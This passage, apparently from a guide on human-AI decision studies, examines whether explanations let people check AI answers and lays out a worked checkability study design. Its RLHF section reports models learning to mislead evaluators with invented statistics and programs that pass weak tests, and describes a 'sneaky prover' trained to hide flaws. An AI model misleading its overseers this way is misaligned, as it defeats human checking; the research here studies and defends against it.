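Quotations in an AI's explanation don't have the same effect as the source itself. In written comments, judges often said that ChatGPT's explanations were convincing because they quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Fok and Weld's Einstein example works only if the judge can trust that the sentence comes from the source. Researchers studying quoted evidence therefore have to decide whether to show judges the original, and whether to include quotations that are false or out of context.

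### Why explanations helped with law school questions in 2026

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an April 2026 experiment with one of the best results for explanations. A language model's explanations raised accuracy on LSAT questions by 24 points and recovery from wrong advice by 20 points. Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from explanations on the same kind of question.

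The two studies differ in many ways. For example, the 2026 study paid university students in science and engineering for each correct answer, while Bansal and colleagues recruited online workers. But one arm of the 2026 study helps to rule out some of these differences. It gave the same kind of students the expert explanations from the earlier experiment, with an AI that was also right on six of ten questions.

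Those expert explanations again helped little, raising accuracy by only 7 points over the answer-only arm and recovery from wrong advice by about 9 points, to 36.2%. If the students themselves were the reason for the better result, the expert explanations should have helped them more, so the cause more likely lies in the explanations.

The explanations differed most obviously in what they covered. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences about each of the four answer choices, describing what the choice said and how it related to the argument in the question, and they showed the output unedited. The expert explanations were rationales of at most two sentences each. A judge who read about all four choices could compare them, and might notice that the AI's description of a rejected choice fitted the question better than its description of the chosen one.

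This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because the texts also differed in author, length and style. To test it, a researcher could show one group all of the model's comments and another group only its comment on the chosen answer. If the gain disappears in the second group, it came from comparing the choices.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that the earlier LSAT explanations failed because they were too complicated. The 2026 result is evidence that complexity was not the only reason, since comments on four choices are probably more work to read than a two-sentence argument for one.

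The evidence is weaker for recovery than for accuracy. It comes from 20 people per arm and the four questions that the AI got wrong, so one or two unusually revealing explanations could have produced much of the 20-point gain. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy (H = 22.30), which is probably a copying error, so the published test doesn't establish whether recovery differed between the arms.

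The same researchers found no such gain from verbal explanations in their experiments with visual puzzles. They suggest that people found it hard to translate words into shapes, whereas LSAT questions and their explanations are both verbal. The maze experiments fit this idea, since the line on the maze helped and written directions didn't. A designer should therefore put the explanation where the judge has to check, for instance by marking the part of an image that a sentence describes.

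### Arguments against the AI's answer

A natural remedy for the persuasive effect of one-sided explanations is to show judges the case against the answer as well. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by stating that Neptune has 14 known moons, "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13". It also treated proposals for future missions as evidence that a second spacecraft had already been there.

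This shows how two-sided arguments could make an answer checkable. If arguments for the false side tend to contain visible mistakes, a judge can compare the two sides without knowing anything about Neptune.

In the experiment, seeing both sides reduced overreliance on the claims where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong. But where the one-sided explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so this loss alone lowers overall accuracy by

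0.78 × 14 = 10.9 points.

To make up for it, accuracy on the other 22% of claims would have had to rise from 35% to about 85%. That would be surprising, because people who had the Wikipedia passages scored 54% on this task.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because judges who read the one-sided explanation saw ChatGPT's verdict and judges who read both sides didn't. Removing the verdict may explain part of both the benefit and the loss. Palod and colleagues kept the AI's answer on the screen with their two-sided explanations, which is the better way to test the arguments themselves.

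In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried showing the case against an AI's answer only when people seemed to trust the AI too much. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, decided again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was above 8, the AI's next answer came with a *counter-explanation*, one or two reasons why that answer might be wrong.

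The experiment had three versions. In two, members of the public answered school science questions with an AI that stated its confidence accurately in one version and overstated it in the other. In the third, doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. Trust predicted overreliance well. When doctors first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.

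Showing counter-explanations when people's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% compared with no intervention, and people's final decisions also became more accurate. Showing them on every problem helped less, and with the overconfident AI, highly trusting people did worse than with no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading counter-explanations closely if they always appear.

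Another possible reason is that the researchers compared moments of high trust in each arm, but the arms themselves can change people's trust. If constant counter-explanations make most people more cautious, those who still report high trust will be unusually credulous. They would accept more wrong answers than the high-trust group in another arm, even if the counter-explanations helped everyone who read them. Comparisons over all the problems avoid this difficulty. In those comparisons, counter-explanations shown at high trust also did better than no intervention in almost every case, but the differences were smaller and the researchers did not test them for significance.

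It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the arguments. In a separate experiment on the science questions, when people's trust was high, the researchers made them wait ten seconds before deciding. This also reduced their mistakes about when to follow the AI, although it gave them no new information. A study of counter-explanations should therefore include an arm with the same delay and no counter-argument. Without that arm, a researcher can't tell whether people found a flaw in the answer or just took longer to think.

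### A pre-test for checkability

Before the main study, a designer can test whether an explanation allows checking by showing a judge an answer with a known error. The designer records whether the judge can find the error using only what is on the screen, and how long it takes.

The pre-test needs a small group of people like the judges in the main study, but who won't take part in it. The designer shows them some of the AI's wrong answers with their explanations, mixed with right answers, and says that some contain errors. They earn money for deciding correctly whether each answer is wrong and, if it is, for pointing to the flaw. A second group does the same with the answers alone. The designer records four things for each group:

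- how often people reject a wrong answer *and* identify a real flaw;
- how often they reject a wrong answer for a bad reason or none;
- how often they reject a right answer;
- how long each decision takes.

Asking people to identify the flaw separates checking from general suspicion. A person who rejects everything would catch every wrong answer but identify no flaws. People may also spot some errors from their own knowledge, so the second group is needed to show how much the explanation contributes. Ten people per wrong answer are too few to measure the detection rate precisely, but they are enough to distinguish errors almost everyone finds from errors almost nobody finds.

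Theta's explanation about fingerprints would fail this test because nothing in it reveals the mistake, while the one about Brazil's population would pass because a reader can find the error with one division. Both are fluent paragraphs of supporting facts, so a designer who classified explanations only by type would put them in the same category.

The time matters because it affects whether judges in the main study have a reason to check. Suppose they rule each answer right or wrong. Let L be the share of wrong answers that they reject after checking, and F the share of right answers that they mistakenly reject. Compared with accepting everything, checking raises their accuracy by

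(1 − p) × L − p × F.

If the AI is right 80% of the time, L is 60% and F is 5%, checking raises accuracy by 12 − 4 = 8 points. With a payment of 25 cents per correct decision, that earns a judge an extra 2 cents per answer. At a minute per check, this is $1.20 an hour, and a sensible judge may not bother. If the AI is right only half the time, the same check earns 6.9 cents, or about $4 an hour. So a study can find high overreliance even when its explanations are checkable, because checking earned judges too little.

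People in the pre-test are told to look for errors, so they will usually find a larger share of them than judges in the main study. If they can't find the errors, the explanation needs to change. If they find them in a few seconds but the judges still accept the wrong answers, the designer should first try paying more for correct decisions or making the faulty step easier to see.

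## A worked design for a checkability study

Most of the wrong answers in the experiments above came from older AI systems or from the researchers themselves. The results may not show how well people can check a current language model's work, because developers train these models partly on human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. When raters overlook an error, this training rewards it, so the errors that remain may be the ones people are worst at catching.

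### Errors from models trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's answer and its argument. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

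| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong acceptance rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: arguments that people had rated as convincing | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: answers that chatbot users generally prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. The rates in the table cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, about 100 in each comparison. The reading questions had two options, so both versions chose the same wrong answer and only their arguments for it differed.

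The evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones; a general readiness to accept can't explain the increases. In the programming task, acceptance rose by 14.3 points and the share of mistaken judgements rose by 14.4. Accepting more right programs would have reduced mistakes, so if the model's accuracy stayed the same, almost all of the extra acceptance went to wrong programs. By the same calculation, accepted right answers in the reading task, as a share of all answers, rose by about 1 point with the general reward and fell by about 5 with the reward based on rated arguments.

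Their comments suggest why. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for both options or cited evidence that made no sense. Afterwards it argued for only one and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, but wrong ones could still pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues had designed the programming reward to imitate how people check programs, and the model learned to satisfy that kind of check. When they rewarded true correctness instead, acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less.

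These models were much weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are of historical interest. The researchers also dropped evaluators who did badly in a training phase, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model, so less careful users might accept even more. Because every evaluator on the reading task saw an argument, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better with the answer alone.

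### Outputs trained to be checked

Kirchner and Chen trained models in the opposite direction, with the helpful and sneaky provers described at the start. For comparison, they also trained a model only to get the right final answer. It became very accurate at school mathematics, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately. By the end of the helpful prover's training, people judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than the starting model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

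The evidence about the helpful prover is fairly good. It comes from 15,983 judgements by 75 people. The solutions were balanced between right and wrong, so higher accuracy means people were better at telling them apart.

The evidence that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the solutions from each round of training in order, over about a month. Fatigue may have lowered their accuracy on the later rounds, and the researchers call the data potentially flawed.

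Kim and Lee later split the work between two models to avoid the legibility tax. One solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the finished solution in a form that is easier to verify. Because the answer stays fixed, this is also a convenient way to produce formats for a checkability study.

### Studies since 2025

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest update to the RLHF experiment, but it relies mainly on AI raters. It follows two open models through several stages of training and looks at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the raters failed to catch when they saw only the answer. When the raters also read one model's justifications, they caught 71.7% of these wrong answers at an early stage of its training and 60.2% after a stage of training on human preferences.

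Zhu and colleagues also ran a small study with 19 students, who judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the standard error of the difference is over 4 points, which is too large to tell whether justifications helped or hurt. The students also needed little help, since they judged most answers correctly without a justification. So we don't know whether preference training still makes a model's errors harder for *people* to catch.

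Two other studies compared formats for the same reasoning. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who saw ordinary text were right 73.5% of the time, and those who saw the reasoning as an interactive diagram were right 85.6% of the time. But nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. If the diagram had only made students reject 15 points more of everything, right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by

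0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15 = 12 points,

which is the whole gain. Other evidence suggests that the diagram did help. Students who saw it identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for text, and suspicion alone would hardly achieve that. The significance tests are less reassuring, because the paper gives an identical test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, probably by mistake. With one right solution per student, the study also says little about how often each format leads people to reject correct work.

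Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants. When a solution contained a planted error, participants found the step containing it 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning and 57.1% of the time in a plan-first format, which sets out a plan before the reasoning. They wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct step-by-step solutions and 19.2% of correct plan-first solutions. Yet participants named the plan-first format as their favourite more often than any other.

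This is further evidence against choosing a format by its ratings, but the ranking of formats is tentative. Each participant judged one problem in all six formats, so they could compare the versions and spot the one that disagreed. The false-alarm rates are also consistent with only 2 and 5 mistakes, each out of 26 judgements.

None of these studies shows how often people would accept wrong answers from today's models. A designer can reuse their methods but has to measure the rates again with outputs from the model being studied.

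### The design

Suppose a team wants to know whether people can check an AI's answers to hard mathematics problems, and whether a special format would help. It compares the answer alone with two formats:

- *Worked solution*: the solution as the model wrote it.
- *Checkable steps*: the same solution, which a second model has rewritten as numbered steps. Each step comes with a quick test that the reader can carry out, such as putting a value back into an equation. The rewriter doesn't give the result of the test.

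The rest of the design is as follows.

| Choice | In this study |
|---|---|
| Judges | Adults who can follow school mathematics but can't solve most of the problems |
| Items | 100 problems, each with one right and one wrong AI solution |
| Each judge sees | Eight problems, four with a right answer and four with a wrong one, in random order |
| Timing | The problem and the AI's output appear together, for up to five minutes |
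| Task | Rule the answer right or wrong, then give a reason in a sentence |
| Pay | 50 cents for each correct ruling, on top of a fixed fee |
| Main outcome | Change in the wrong acceptance rate from the answer-only arm, reported beside the change in the right acceptance rate |

**Items.** The team runs the model many times on several hundred problems and keeps the ones it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For each problem, it picks one right and one wrong solution at random and shows each judge only one of them. Right and wrong answers therefore come from equally hard problems. Kirchner and Chen collected their solutions in a similar way, with 128 attempts at each problem. On about a third of their problems, the attempts were all right or all wrong.

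However, this leaves out errors the model makes every time, which may be more convincing. The team should also have an expert read the 100 solutions with right answers and replace any that use faulty reasoning, because a careful judge might reasonably reject those.

The expert should also record the type of each error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that both people and AI models have most trouble with omissions, since nothing on the page looks wrong. A pool of mostly arithmetic errors would make a format look better than it is. Judges should get a list of error types only if ordinary users will have one, because a list can change how many errors they catch. In the same study, AI judges caught 31% of omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when given a list, with no more false alarms.

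**Formats.** The rewriter must keep the model's answer and must not be told which answers are wrong. The team checks all 200 rewritten solutions for changed answers before recruiting participants. Sometimes the rewriter will correct a step but leave a final answer that contradicts it. The team should count these cases but keep them in the study, because real users would see them too.

The design includes the tests because tidier presentation alone may not help raters judge answers. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications in a more structured, professional or simple style. On school mathematics, all three styles made AI raters slightly worse at judging the answers. Rewriting helped when the rewriter compared the solution with the model's other attempts and pointed out disagreements, which gave the raters new information.

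**Timing and task.** Judges don't solve the problem themselves before seeing the AI's answer, because doing so could make them more careful than ordinary users. The time limit should let almost everyone in a pilot finish, since a short limit such as 45 seconds would favour the answer-only arm, which has the least to read. Judges give a reason whether they accept or reject an answer, so that rejecting is no more work than accepting. The reasons also show whether judges who rejected a wrong answer had found a real flaw.

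**Exclusions.** The team can screen people for reading and mathematics skills before assigning them to arms. After that, it shouldn't remove anyone for accepting every answer, since that is the behaviour it wants to measure.

### How many judges

Suppose judges accept 50% of wrong answers in the answer-only arm, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements of wrong answers needed in each arm is

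(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385.

A fall from 50% to 40% requires the same number.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people accept more than others. If each judge sees m wrong answers and the correlation between two of a judge's rulings is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With ρ = 0.1 and four wrong answers per judge, the factor is 1.3, so the team needs about 500 judgements in each arm, from 125 judges. With two wrong answers per judge, the factor is 1.1, and each arm needs about 424 judgements from roughly 210 judges. Longer sessions greatly reduce the number of judges to recruit, as long as judges don't tire.

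### How many wrong answers

The figure of 125 judges doesn't yet allow for the choice of wrong answers. Suppose, as before, that a format's true effect varies between wrong answers with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 125 judges in each arm, the chance of detecting a 10-point average rise is then:

| Different wrong answers | Standard error from judges | Standard error from items | Combined | Power |
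|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 24% |
| 25 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 46% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 69% |

With eight wrong answers, power would reach only about 29% even with an unlimited number of judges. With 100 wrong answers, the team can get back to 80% power by recruiting about 180 judges per arm, or 540 in total. Each wrong answer then gets about seven rulings per arm, which is too few to tell which answers mislead people but enough for a good estimate of the average across answers. The analysis should treat both judges and items as sources of random variation, or its confidence intervals will be too narrow.

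This assumes one main comparison, between checkable steps and the answer alone. If the team considers both formats equally important, it should use a stricter significance threshold of 2.5% for each, which would require about 245 judges per arm.

### A decision rule written in advance

Before collecting data, the team publishes the rule it will apply. Each change is the format's rate minus the answer-only rate, with a 95% confidence interval.

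- If the interval for the change in wrong acceptance is entirely above zero, the format increases overreliance.
- If that interval is entirely below zero, and the interval for right acceptance rules out a fall of 10 points or more, the team recommends the format.
- The team says that the format improves discrimination only if right acceptance minus wrong acceptance rose, with an interval entirely above zero.
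- In any other case, it reports the intervals and makes no recommendation.

The 10-point limit is a judgement about how much correct work it is acceptable for users to reject. A team might allow a larger fall on a task where wrong answers are dangerous. Choosing the limit before seeing the results matters because it keeps the team from picking one that favours its format.

With 180 judges in each arm, the interval for each change extends about 7 points either way. If measured wrong acceptance changed by 3 points, the true change could still be a useful reduction or a harmful rise, so the team couldn't call the format harmless.

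### Three patterns of results

These invented results show how the rule works. The last two columns give the judges' accuracy with an AI that is right half the time, as in the study, and with one that is right 90% of the time, assuming the acceptance rates stay the same.

| Result | Right acceptance rate | Wrong acceptance rate | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
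| Answer only | 60% | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| Format brings better discrimination | 72% | 38% | 67% | 71% |
| Format brings more acceptance of everything | 72% | 62% | 55% | 69% |
| Format brings more suspicion of everything | 48% | 38% | 55% | 49% |

If judges discriminate better with the format, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the team can recommend it. If their written reasons also identify real flaws in the answers more often than in the answer-only arm, the format probably worked by letting them check.

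The conclusion applies only to the kind of errors used in the study. To test whether the format also protects against persuasive errors, the team could repeat the study with wrong solutions from a model told to hide a subtle flaw, as Kirchner and Chen did with their sneaky prover. If the benefit disappears, the format helps people catch ordinary mistakes but not deliberately hidden ones.

If judges accepted more right and wrong answers alike, the format increased overreliance without helping them tell which answers to doubt. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it would still raise accuracy by 10 points, almost as much as the format that improved discrimination. A company that measured only accuracy in ordinary use could easily mistake one format for the other. This format may be worth having if mistakes do little harm, but the company shouldn't rely on its users to catch wrong answers.

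**More suspicion of everything.** Judges' acceptance rates fell by 12 points for both wrong and right answers, so the format fails the second part of the rule. It would look like a success if the team reported only the drop for wrong answers. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might have had the same effect. The format could still be useful where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, but the team can't say that it made the answers easier to check.

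### A checklist for published studies

The same considerations help in judging someone else's study. Here is an invented abstract:

> Two hundred nurses reviewed 20 medication orders. Half worked alone, and half saw an AI's recommendation with a written rationale. The AI was right on 17 orders. Nurses with the AI decided correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% for nurses working alone (p < 0.001). On the three orders where the AI was wrong, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.21). Of the nurses who saw rationales, 88% found them helpful. Rationales therefore allow nurses to verify AI recommendations.

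| Question to ask | This abstract |
|---|---|
| Are there separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers? | No. A nurse who always followed the AI would score 85%, so a score of 84% is no sign of checking. |
| Did the comparison arm see the same answers without the explanation? | No. It saw no AI at all, so the recommendations alone could account for the gain. |
| How many different wrong answers were there? | Three. If effects vary between items as assumed above, the choice of items alone gives a standard error of about 12 points. |
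| Do the authors treat a non-significant difference as no difference? | Apparently. A confidence interval would show how much harm the data allow. |
| Did the judges need help to tell whether an answer was right? | Often not, since nurses working alone were right 74% of the time. |
| Do ratings stand in for performance? | Partly. Nurses may find a rationale helpful because it convinced them. |
| Where did the errors come from, and whom did the authors exclude? | The abstract doesn't say. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, and removing nurses who always agreed would hide overreliance. |

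The figures support a narrower claim, that nurses made more correct decisions with this AI and its rationales than without either, on a set of orders the AI usually got right. To test whether the rationales help nurses verify recommendations, the study would need a group that sees only the recommendations, and many more orders that the AI gets wrong.
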